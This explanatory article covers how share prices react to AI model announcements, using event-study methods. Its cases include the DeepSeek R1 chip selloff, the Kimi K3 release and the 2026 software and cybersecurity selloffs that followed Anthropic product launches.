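# Stock-market reactions to AI model announcements and what they reveal about investors' expectations

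## How share prices respond to news, and how the response is measured

When a company announces a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, share prices sometimes move sharply within hours, and the shares that move often belong to other companies. In January 2025, for example, chip makers lost hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in one day as investors reacted to a cheap model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab (a company or division that trains large AI models). Economists study these movements because people who trade shares stake money on their beliefs, including who will profit from AI and how soon it will change the wider economy. To infer those beliefs from share prices, economists need a theory of what information a price reflects and a way to separate the effect of one piece of news from the effects of everything else that happened that day.

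### What a share price contains

A share entitles its owner to a slice of a company's future profits. A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because the owner has to wait for it and may never get it. Investors therefore discount future profits: they divide each amount by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting, where r is the yearly return they demand. The price is the sum:

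P = E[D₁]/(1 + r) + E[D₂]/(1 + r)² + E[D₃]/(1 + r)³ + …

Here E[D₁] is the profit that investors expect one share to bring its owner in the first year, E[D₂] is the same for the second year, and so on. The present value of these profits depends heavily on when they arrive. If r is 8%, $100 due in twenty years is worth about $21 now, and $100 due in ten years is worth about $46. News that AI profits will come a decade sooner can therefore more than double their present value, even if nobody expects the profits to be larger.

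The formula contains expectations, so the price already reflects what investors expect. Suppose a share will be worth $110 if the company's next model works as promised and $90 if it doesn't, and investors put the chance of success at 90%. The share trades at about $108. If the model works, the price rises by $2, which is less than 2%. If the model fails, the price falls by $18, or about 17%. A great advance may therefore leave the price unchanged if everyone foresaw it, and the price can fall after the release of an impressive model if investors expected a slightly better one.

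### The event study

To measure the surprise in a piece of news, researchers use an event study, a method that compares how far a price moved around a dated event with how far it would probably have moved anyway. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Fix the event date and the event window, meaning the days around the announcement over which the price movement counts. The event date is the day on which investors first learn the news, and Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise keeping the window as short as possible. It usually includes the day after the announcement, because companies often publish news once the market has closed.
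2. Take a stretch of earlier trading days (120 is a common choice) and fit the market model to them: R = a + b × (market return). R is the share's daily return, a is its average return on days when the market stands still, and b is its sensitivity to the market. A share with b = 1.5 tends to rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. The event window stays out of this stretch, so that the event can't distort the estimate of normal behaviour.
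3. For each day in the window, put the market's actual return into the equation and subtract the result from the share's actual return. What remains is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over the window, and compare the total with the share's ordinary day-to-day noise.

In an invented example, a chip maker is worth $1 trillion. On earlier days, a was 0.05% and b was 1.5, and the part of the daily return that the equation failed to predict had a standard deviation of 2%. An AI lab then launches a model on a Tuesday.

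| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.2% | −0.25% | −0.75% | −0.5% |
| Tuesday | −1.0% | −1.45% | −6.45% | −5.0% |
| Wednesday | +0.4% | +0.65% | +1.15% | +0.5% |

The abnormal returns add up to −5.0%, or about $50 billion. Whether that is more than noise depends on the window. Over three days the standard deviation grows to 2% × √3, about 3.5%, so the total is only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, and chance alone would produce something that large about 15% of the time. Tuesday by itself is 2.5 standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance about once in eighty days. The same fall passes the customary 5% test with a one-day window and fails it with a three-day window. (This is also why a researcher should choose the window before looking at the result.)

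MacKinlay's demonstration used 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial index between 1989 and 1993. He sorted them by how far earnings differed from analysts' average forecast. The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was +0.97% when earnings beat the forecast by more than 2.5%, −0.68% when they fell short by more than 2.5%, and −0.09%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they were close to the forecast. Prices also reflected some of the surprise before the announcement. Companies with good news gained an abnormal 1.0% over the preceding twenty trading days, nearly half of the 2.2% they had gained by the day after the announcement.

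Short windows make sense only if prices adjust fast, as they seem to do after earnings news. Wu et al. (2025) found that share prices fully reflect the content of an earnings press release by the time the market opens.

These are averages over hundreds of announcements. Explaining why a particular share moved on a given day is much harder. According to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, the gap between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts explains only about 5% of the variation in same-day price movements. In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) gave AI models the text of earnings announcements to explain these movements. They ran the test live, on nearly 2,000 announcements in late 2025, so that no model could have seen the outcome during its training. The best systems explained close to 20%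 of the variation, compared with 8% for standard methods. Koijen and Levy's slides include one of the rules the systems developed as they learned from their errors, which was to assume that good news is already in the price, so record profits and 20% growth count as neutral.

So more than four fifths of the variation remains unexplained, even with the full text. Koijen and Levy don't regard the rest as pure noise, and expect better models to explain much more of it. But earnings reports are easier to analyse than model launches, because they come on scheduled dates and contain a number that can be compared with a published forecast. A model launch has no published forecast of that kind, so anyone who confidently explains why a share fell 4% on launch day is claiming more than the best available tools can show even for earnings reports.

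### What a model announcement can tell investors

An earnings report is mostly news about one company. A model announcement can carry several kinds of news at once, and each kind bears on different companies. (Compute, below, means the computing work, and the chips that do it, used to train AI models and to run them.)

| Kind of news | Shares it may raise | Shares it may lower |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model does tasks that earlier models failed at | The lab's owner; chip makers and cloud companies, if customers will use AI more | Companies selling work that the model could replace |
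| Cost: the same work takes less compute | Companies that buy AI for their own products | Chip makers, if fewer chips will now be enough |
| Competition: a rival lab has caught up | Companies that buy AI, if prices fall | Owners of the labs that were ahead |
| Demand for chips: the lab plans to use more compute than investors thought | Chip makers | Companies that have to pay for the compute |
| Threat to other businesses: the lab enters a new trade | The lab's owner | Companies already in that trade |

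The same news can push a share price in both directions. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for each task. Total demand for compute rises by half if the lower price leads customers to run three times as many tasks, but falls by a quarter if they run only one and a half times as many. A chip maker's share price after such an announcement therefore depends on how investors expect customers to respond, which they can't learn from the announcement. Share-price reactions are even harder to interpret for cloud companies, because one company may rent compute to AI labs, sell competing models of its own, and own a stake in one of the labs. An abnormal return near zero could mean that investors learned nothing, or that they learned two important things whose effects on the price cancelled out.

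Comparing how different companies' shares respond to the same news can help show how investors interpreted it. MacKinlay describes how economists did this with mergers. In 1965 Henry Manne reasoned that the shares of both buyer and target should rise if mergers created market power, but only the target's should rise if the buyer was simply paying for control. Later event studies found that the targets of successful takeovers gained more than 20% on average and the buyers close to nothing, which fits the second explanation. The same comparison can be made for AI launches. If shares in chip makers fall while those of companies that buy AI rise, investors probably took the announcement as news about cost. If chip makers' shares rise while software companies' fall, investors more likely took it as news about capability.

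### Which companies investors could trade

Until 2026, the labs that made AI models mostly had no listed shares to watch after a launch. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were private. Google DeepMind belonged to a listed company, Alphabet, but Alphabet's share price also depends on advertising and much else. Investors with a view about AI progress traded proxies instead: chipmakers, cloud companies that rent out compute, and software firms that AI might help or replace.

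This changed in stages. Anthropic disclosed on June 1, 2026 that it was moving toward an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, and OpenAI announced a confidential filing a week later (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company, went public that month. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Anthropic's shares first traded on November 19 (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

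A proxy's share price moves less than the value of the lab it stands in for. If an investment group holds a tenth of its value in one lab's shares, a model launch that makes the lab worth 20% more should raise the group's price by 2%, and many shares move that much on an ordinary day. Proxies do sometimes react visibly to news about a lab. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell in June 2026 on a report that OpenAI might delay its listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). That report, though, was about the timing of a share sale rather than a model.

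Anthropic's listing doesn't immediately solve the problem, because the market model needs months of earlier prices and the shares had traded for only about two weeks by early December 2026. For new listings, researchers sometimes set a to 0 and b to 1, which means subtracting only the market's return from the share's return. MacKinlay recommends this only where necessary, since it can bias the result. If a share's true b is 2 and the market falls 3%, this method produces an abnormal return of −3% even with no company news.

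### Where the method can mislead

Confounding news, meaning other news in the same event window that could have moved the price, is a constant problem in AI because labs release models close together. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on the same day, March 14, 2023, so no event window, however short, can separate their effects. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro one day after xAI, Musk's AI lab, released Grok 4.1.

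Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that outsiders often see a model before the public does: METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days early, and government institutes in the US and UK tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. If some of the news reaches traders this way, the price moves before the measurement window opens and the measured reaction is too small. Andrews and Farboodi, who study government bonds, therefore open their main window 30 trading days before each release. However, a longer window includes more unrelated news, and with 30 release dates spread over 38 calendar months, many of their windows overlap.

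The small number of events also makes reactions hard to detect. MacKinlay calculated how often a standard test would detect a true abnormal return of 1% when the noise has a standard deviation of 2%. The test succeeds 8% of the time with one event, 61% with twenty and 94% with fifty. If the noise doubles, as it roughly does over a window of several days, twenty events give only a 20% chance of detection. Adding more companies is only a limited help. Twenty chip makers that fall on the same afternoon have all reacted to one piece of news, so treating them as twenty separate events makes the result look far more certain than it is.

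Event studies of shares are good at finding relative winners and losers, but they are poorly suited to detecting a change in investors' expectations for the whole economy, because they subtract the market's movement from each share's return. Suppose a launch persuaded investors that the whole economy would grow faster, and every share rose by 2%. The market return would also be 2%, so the abnormal returns would average about zero.

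A share price can change because investors expect different profits or because they discount the same profits differently, and you can't tell which from the price alone. Suppose a company will pay its owners $5 a share next year, the payments will grow 3% a year forever, and investors demand a return of 8%. The discounted payments add up to 5/(0.08 − 0.03), or $100 a share. If investors come to expect growth of 3.5%, the price rises to about $111. If they expect the same growth but will accept a return of 7.5%, the price also rises to about $111. Good news about AI could have either effect. It could also raise both expected profits and the return investors demand, in which case the price might hardly move. Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds because a bond's payments are fixed in advance, so a change in its price has to come from the discounting.

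## The fall in chip shares after DeepSeek's cheaper model

The best-known share-price reaction to an AI model came on January 27, 2025, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, which had published the low cost of training its V3 model a month earlier and released a stronger model, R1, a week earlier. The episode is hard to interpret because several worries could have made investors sell, and most of the important facts were already public.

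### From the technical report to the fall

In late December 2024 DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. It described a general-purpose model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and put its training cost at $5.576 million.

R1 followed on January 20, 2025. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. It was also open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, rates it roughly level with OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60.

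The US stock market was closed that day. Later that week, President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. This was good news for chip makers, and AI shares rallied on Wednesday, January 22. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's chat app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday the selling began in Asia and spread to Europe and then New York.

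The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 3.07% and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.46%, while the Dow Jones rose 0.65%, according to RTTNews' *Tech Sell-off Pushes Nasdaq Down By Over 3 P.c* (2025). The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 9.2% in its worst day since March 2020. Most of the share prices below come from Carew, Cooper and Banerjee's closing report, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). Apple's and Meta's come from Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025), and Amazon's from Taboga.

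| What the company mainly sells | Change on January 27, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia −17.0%, Broadcom −17.4%, Marvell −19.1% |
| Machines for making chips | ASML −7% |
| Data-centre equipment | Vertiv −29.9% |
| Electricity | Vistra −28.3%, Constellation −20.8%, NRG −13.2% |
| Software and cloud computing | Oracle −13.8%, Microsoft −2.1% |
| Consumer devices and internet services | Alphabet −4.2%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9%, Apple +3.3% |

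Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in one day, more than double the previous record for a one-day loss by any company, which Nvidia had set the September before. Carew and colleagues report that its shares closed at $118.42, down $24.20 (16.97%) from Friday's $142.62, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* gives a closing price of $118.50. Carew and colleagues put the lost market value at $593 billion, while Tom's Hardware and Insurance Journal (2026) put it at $589 billion. Dividing these totals by $24.20 gives 24.5 billion and 24.3 billion shares, so the reports probably used different share counts.

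### What the $5.6 million paid for

The training cost was the product of two numbers. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, a type of graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and counted the hours they ran:

- 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text
- 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer documents
- 5,000 for the final tuning

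That makes 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which brings the cost to $5,576,000.

The total is therefore what one successful training run would have cost on rented chips. According to the technical report, it excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data, and the cost of owning a cluster, because it is based only on GPU-hours. It does not cover R1 either, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further. That stage cost about $294,000 in compute, Taboga notes, but the figure only came out in September 2025.

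Much of the coverage compared the $5.6 million cost of training V3 with broader spending. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), for instance, set it against the billions that US technology companies had put into AI, which paid for research, failed experiments, data centres and running models for customers. A fairer comparison is with another single training run, such as that of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and took about 30.8 million GPU-hours. At the same $2 an hour, that would cost $62 million, or eleven times as much as V3. The real gap was a little wider because Meta used a faster chip. DeepSeek's saving was therefore large, but much smaller than comparisons with whole budgets suggested.

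The 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported is plausible for a model of V3's design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for training compute to that design and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Many researchers doubted DeepSeek's account, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 of Nvidia's more advanced H100 chips, as Kahn (2025) reported in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*. But DeepSeek could have owned many more chips and still have used only 2,048 of them for this run.

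### How much of Nvidia's fall was abnormal

The market model requires an estimate of b, Nvidia's sensitivity to the market. If we assume that b was 2, which is reasonable for a volatile chip maker, and that a was about zero, the S&P 500's fall of 1.46% implies a fall of 2.92% for Nvidia. Nvidia actually fell 16.97%, so its abnormal return was about −14.0%, or roughly $490 billion of the $589 billion loss in market value. If b was 1, the abnormal return would be −15.5%.

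Even these numbers are probably too small, because Nvidia was itself a large part of the index. If it made up 6% of the S&P 500, its fall took a percentage point off the index, and the other companies together fell only about 0.5%. Measured against those companies, with b still at 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −16%.

The choice of b hardly matters here, because even the smallest of these estimates is more than four standard deviations from zero if the ordinary noise in Nvidia's daily return had a standard deviation of 3%. The event date matters far more. A three-day window centred on the first trading day after R1's release would have ended on January 22, during the Stargate rally, and missed the fall completely. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which pools many model releases, avoids this problem by entering R1 twice, on January 20 and again on January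 27 as a "market recognition" event. However, choosing a date because prices moved guarantees that it will show a reaction.

### Why investors sold

The usual explanation is that investors expected AI to need fewer chips. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's success could mean less demand for chips, new power plants and large data centres. The losses fit this explanation well. Vertiv and Vistra, which don't compete with DeepSeek but sell more when AI companies build more data centres, fell further than Nvidia. Apple and Meta, which stood to save money if AI became cheaper, rose.

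Some of this pessimism rested on mistakes about R1. Kahn wrote that it was small enough to run on a laptop, and one fund manager told Reuters that it was meant for phones and PCs rather than data centres. Those descriptions fit only the small versions that DeepSeek released alongside it. Running the full model required GPUs worth roughly $100,000 to $120,000, according to estimates collected in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025).

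Investors may also have decided that US labs had lost their lead, but this is a poor explanation for most of the losses in the table. A power company's sales don't depend on which lab is ahead. They might suffer if customers moved to models running in China, but anyone could run R1 in an American data centre, and Microsoft and Amazon soon offered it on theirs. Investors could still have been very worried about the US lead. Alphabet and Microsoft fell, and so did SoftBank (by 8.3%), which was about to put $19 billion into Stargate alongside OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so even a steep drop in what investors thought the labs were worth would barely have shown in share prices.

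A third worry was about export controls. The US government restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the rules. Critics took DeepSeek's success as a sign that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese labs to become more efficient. The implications for Nvidia were unclear, because it could sell more to China if the government dropped the controls but would sell less if the government tightened them. Neither outcome would explain a 28% fall in the shares of an American power company. Investors who believed Wang's claim about hidden H100s had less reason to sell, since it implied that good models still required many Nvidia chips.

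The size of the fall probably owed something to a crowded trade, in which many investors hold the same shares for the same reason and try to sell at the same time. Nvidia's shares had risen about 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, to 56 times the company's yearly earnings. At that price, a small drop in expected growth can cause a large fall. As a crude illustration, suppose Nvidia paid out all its earnings and they grew at a steady rate forever. A price of 56 times earnings would then imply that investors' required return was about 1.8 percentage points above the growth rate. If they lowered their forecast of annual growth by less than 0.4 points, the price would fall by 17%. Morningstar's analysts kept their valuation of Nvidia at $130 a share that day, which was below Friday's price and above Monday's.

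Crowding, where many investors hold the same shares, is hard to separate from the worry about chip demand, because the shares that had risen most were those of companies that depended on data-centre construction. But crowding needs some news to trigger a sell-off. Most likely, investors lowered their forecasts of spending on compute, and high prices and crowded positions turned this into a record loss. Other news that weekend, such as Trump's threat of tariffs on Colombia, can't explain why Vistra's shares collapsed while the Dow rose.

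### Why the fall came late

When companies report earnings, share prices reflect the news by the time the market opens. But when chip shares fell, DeepSeek's cost figure had been public for a month, and investors had already had four trading days to react to R1.

Part of the delay makes sense. In December the cost figure applied to a good general-purpose model from a little-known company. R1 showed that DeepSeek could also match OpenAI at reasoning, which made the low cost matter more. Because the claims were DeepSeek's own, a cautious investor might have waited for outsiders to try the model. Taboga dates the main reaction to January 24 to 27, after the first adoption data and independent analyses had circulated. The app's popularity was also new information, because it showed that ordinary users would switch to a Chinese product. Stargate had also just given investors a reason to expect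 more spending on chips.

It's still hard to believe that an app ranking could erase $589 billion of Nvidia's market value. Zhao shows that US Google searches for "DeepSeek" climbed all week and peaked on January 28, which suggests that many investors hadn't paid attention before. The peak came after the fall, though, so some of those searches were about the fall itself. Other investors may have understood the report in December and seen no reason to sell until they expected everyone else to. In either case, Nvidia's price in mid-January didn't reflect a technical document that anyone could read for free. A flat share price after a technical announcement is therefore weak evidence that the announcement was unimportant.

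### Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips

Several people in the industry replied the same day that investors had the effect backwards. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the Jevons paradox, a 19th-century economist's observation that total use of a resource tended to rise when technology made its use more efficient. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, wrote that "the markets are getting it wrong" and that cheaper computing would expand the market for it.

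The paradox holds only if demand responds strongly enough to price. Suppose the compute needed for each task falls by a factor of k, the price falls by the same factor, and customers respond by running k^ε times as many tasks, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly customers respond to price changes. Total compute is then multiplied by k^(ε − 1). If k is 10 and ε is 1.2, total compute rises by 58%. If ε is 0.8, it falls by 37%. The optimists and the sellers could therefore agree about DeepSeek's model and disagree only about whether ε was above 1, which nobody had measured.

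Optimists had several reasons to expect strong demand for chips despite the cheaper model. Kahn wrote that businesses had held back from using reasoning models because they were expensive to run, so a lower price would open up many new uses. Reasoning models also give better answers when they do more computing per question, which gives customers a reason to spend their savings on more compute. Labs could use the more efficient training methods to build better models on the same number of chips. And Morningstar's Nvidia analyst thought that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so Nvidia could lose some orders and still sell everything it made.

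What happened next favoured them:

- **Nvidia's shares** recovered part of the loss the next day. A year later they were 58% above the level they had fallen to, according to Insurance Journal, or about 31% above where they stood before the fall.
- **Nvidia's revenue** nearly doubled in a year. Taboga gives $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion for the same months of 2026.
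- **Cloud companies' spending** rose. In January 2026 analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to make about $475 billion of capital investments that year.
- **Use of AI** grew enormously on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic went from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The closed models of the four leading US labs, which customers can reach only through their owners, handled almost forty times as many tokens as before, although their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

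Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures rule out the simple fear that demand for chips would shrink. But they don't show that low prices caused the growth, because models also became much more capable over those eighteen months, and customers would have wanted more of them anyway. OpenRouter's traffic also rose partly because the service itself grew.

The recovery in chip shares doesn't prove that selling was a mistake. If investors thought there was a one-in-five chance that cheap models would destroy 85% of Nvidia's value, a 17% fall was the right response, even though the loss would probably never come. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a year later that there had been a "massive overreaction". He may be right, but one good outcome isn't enough to show it. The rebound the day after the fall is slightly better evidence of an overreaction, since little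 new information about chip demand could have arrived overnight.

### Studies of DeepSeek's release

If investors saw R1 as news about cost, companies that use AI should have gained while its suppliers lost. Zhao tested this on 3,474 listed US companies, excluding firms that build AI models or make computers and electronics. Zhao counted a company as exposed to generative AI if the technology came up on its earnings calls in 2023 or 2024, and 733 companies qualified. Zhao measured abnormal returns from January 21 to January 28 with an extended market model, which also accounts for the tendency of shares in small companies, and in companies that are cheap relative to their assets, to move together.

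Exposed companies earned abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage points higher than other companies of similar size, age and profitability in the same industry. The gap widened over the following month, so the gain wasn't just a brief burst of enthusiasm. The gain was larger for small and young companies, which have less money to spend on AI, and for companies that do a lot of research and might not want to send their secrets to an outside lab. The AI companies and hardware makers that Zhao left out of the main sample had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

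The six-day window includes Stargate, which might also have lifted companies with an interest in AI, but Zhao also found a significant difference in a shorter window, January 24 to 28, which starts after the Stargate rally. Zhao's estimate of $200 billion in extra market value is less reliable, because it applies the average difference of 1.2% between companies to their combined value of $16.7 trillion. Most of that value probably belongs to a few giants that may have reacted quite differently. The 3,474 companies also aren't independent tests, since their returns all come from the same six days.

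*Silicon Disruption* (2025), another event study, also found a significant negative reaction in US semiconductor shares. In China, however, suppliers gained. In *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, Li studied 152 AI-related A-shares (shares in mainland Chinese companies that trade in Shanghai and Shenzhen). Li took January 20 as the event date, fitted the market model to 120 earlier trading days and used the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, as the market.

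| Average abnormal return, by window | All 152 companies | 38 computing-power companies | 99 application companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day before to one day after | −1.8% | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Release day to ten days after | +5.9% | +15.1% | +4.9% |
| Release day to twenty days after | +3.6% | +28.7% | −1.4% |

The other 15 companies did both kinds of business. If investors everywhere had concluded that AI would need fewer chips, shares in the Chinese computing-power companies should have fallen along with Nvidia's. Perhaps investors expected DeepSeek's success to bring more AI business to China, and more orders for local hardware that US export controls couldn't reach. If so, national competition played some part in the fall in US shares.

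Li's results are too fragile to rely on heavily. When Li replaced the CSI 300 with the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, the average gain over ten days shrank from 5.9% to 1.1%, and the gain over twenty days became a loss of 4.2%, yet Li concludes that the findings hold up. The tests also count each company once for every day in the window, which turns 152 companies into 1,672 observations and makes chance results look significant. Li didn't use the second index to recheck the separate results for computing-power and application companies. Zhao's separate analysis of Chinese companies does support a positive reaction among firms that use AI, and a stronger one than in the US.

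### Kimi K3, a rival without the low price

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best US models but at a much smaller discount than R1. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while R1's price per token had been 96% below that of OpenAI's reasoning model. Taboga compared share prices around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3.

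| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese lab) | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese lab) | not listed | −17.1% |

The indexes fell by almost the same amount after R1 and Kimi K3, but the losses fell on different companies. Taboga interprets R1 as news about how much compute AI needs, and Kimi K3 as news of another capable competitor. Nvidia's much smaller loss after Kimi K3, which wasn't especially cheap, supports the chip-demand explanation of the 2025 fall. By 2026 investors could also trade shares in specialised AI labs, and those shares fell the most when a rival caught up. The 2025 prices may have hidden a similar effect.

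These are raw price changes, not adjusted for movements in the wider market, and the July window also included company earnings, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Some of Nvidia's 4.6% loss surely came from those events. The timing is easier to interpret. Investors reacted to Kimi K3 almost at once, but took a week to react to R1. Within days, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand.

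## Launches of more capable models and tools, and the companies they hurt or helped

DeepSeek's model frightened investors because it was cheap. In most later episodes, an AI lab announced that its software could do a new task, and shares fell most at companies that charged for that task. Anthropic set off three such falls in February 2026, none of them by launching a new model.

### Bard and Gemini 3

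Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% on February 8, 2023, erasing about $100 billion in market value, after a promotional demonstration of its new chatbot, Bard, turned out to contain a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before, and investors who already worried about Google's search business took the mistake as a sign that Google was behind. The shares recovered that spring.

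Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, to strong reviews. Alphabet rose about 3% the next day and about 6% on Monday, November 24, when the S&P 500 also gained about 1.5%. Nvidia fell 2.6% on Tuesday, November 25, after The Information reported that Meta might buy Google's own AI chips. Google had trained Gemini 3 on those chips, which helped to advertise them, but that day's news was about a possible customer. Alphabet kept its gains, and its market value passed $4 trillion in January 2026.

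### The workplace plug-ins

On Friday, January 30, 2026, Anthropic published 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent that carries out multi-step office tasks. The plug-ins adapt the agent to jobs such as sales, marketing and data analysis. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* describes a legal plug-in that reviews contracts, tracks compliance and sorts non-disclosure agreements.

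The heaviest selling came on Tuesday, February 3. It began in Europe with RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which publish legal information, and spread to North America. The figures below come from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

| Main business | Change on February 3, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal information and services | LegalZoom −19.7%, Thomson Reuters −18%, RELX −14%, Wolters Kluwer −13% |
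| Financial data | FactSet −10.5%, Morningstar −9% |
| Advertising | Omnicom −11.2%, Publicis −9% |
| Social media | Snap −8.4%, Pinterest −5.6% |
| Large technology companies | Oracle −3.4%, Microsoft −2.9%, Nvidia −2.8% |

The S&P 500 fell only 0.84%, so nearly all of the legal publishers' losses were abnormal. Goodman puts Thomson Reuters' loss at about 15%, which differs from Reuters' figure probably because Reuters was writing before trading closed. Goodman also reports losses of 7% to 11% for software companies such as DocuSign, Salesforce and Adobe. The evidence on IT services is weaker. Fintool's *Anthropic's Legal AI Plugin Triggers $100 Billion Global Software Selloff* (2026), an article that an AI agent wrote, includes IT outsourcing companies among the losers.

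Some of the losses had other causes. Publicis reported results that day. An analyst at National Bank of Canada had just cut the target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. Thomson Reuters shares had also been falling for a long time. Reuters reports that Tuesday's 18% drop left them 33% down since New Year, so they had already lost about 18% by the end of the first Monday in February.

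The plug-ins seem to have strengthened a belief that many investors already held. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that most of the investors they had spoken to were "overwhelmingly bearish" on Thomson Reuters because they expected specialised AI tools to slow its growth. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment company Schroders, told Reuters that software and data companies were losing their "visibility premium", the extra price investors pay for revenue they can foresee years ahead. McMullan also pointed out that companies that need fewer staff will need fewer software licences, because suppliers often charge for each user. This could hurt a software company even if its customers keep using its product.

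Anthropic had just released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by that Friday Nolan (2026) was already asking in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* whether it would make the selloff worse. The shares had little time to recover before Anthropic's next announcement.

### Security shares, IBM and an essay

On Friday, February 20, at 1 p.m. New York time, Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security. Cybersecurity shares began falling within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). The tool reads a company's code, looks for weaknesses a hacker could use, and suggests fixes for a person to review. Older scanners usually compare each snippet of code with a database of known mistakes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026).

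JFrog, which sells tools for managing and checking software components, lost nearly 25% that day. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* calls the market's reaction both accurate and overreaching. It describes JFrog as the clearest case, because AI agents directly threaten the specialised controls the company sells.

The threat to many of the other companies whose shares fell was much less direct. CrowdStrike detects attacks on computers that are already running, Okta manages logins, and Zscaler filters network traffic. A code scanner does none of these jobs. Yet on Monday, February 23, CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell around 11% and Okta roughly 6%, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Palo Alto Networks also fell, partly because it had reported weak results in the week of the launch, according to Asianet Newsable's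 *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*.

Benzinga reports prices only through the end of Tuesday, when CrowdStrike was down nearly 17% since the announcement and Zscaler was down 11%. Zscaler had lost about that much on Monday alone, so it had probably regained some of its losses.

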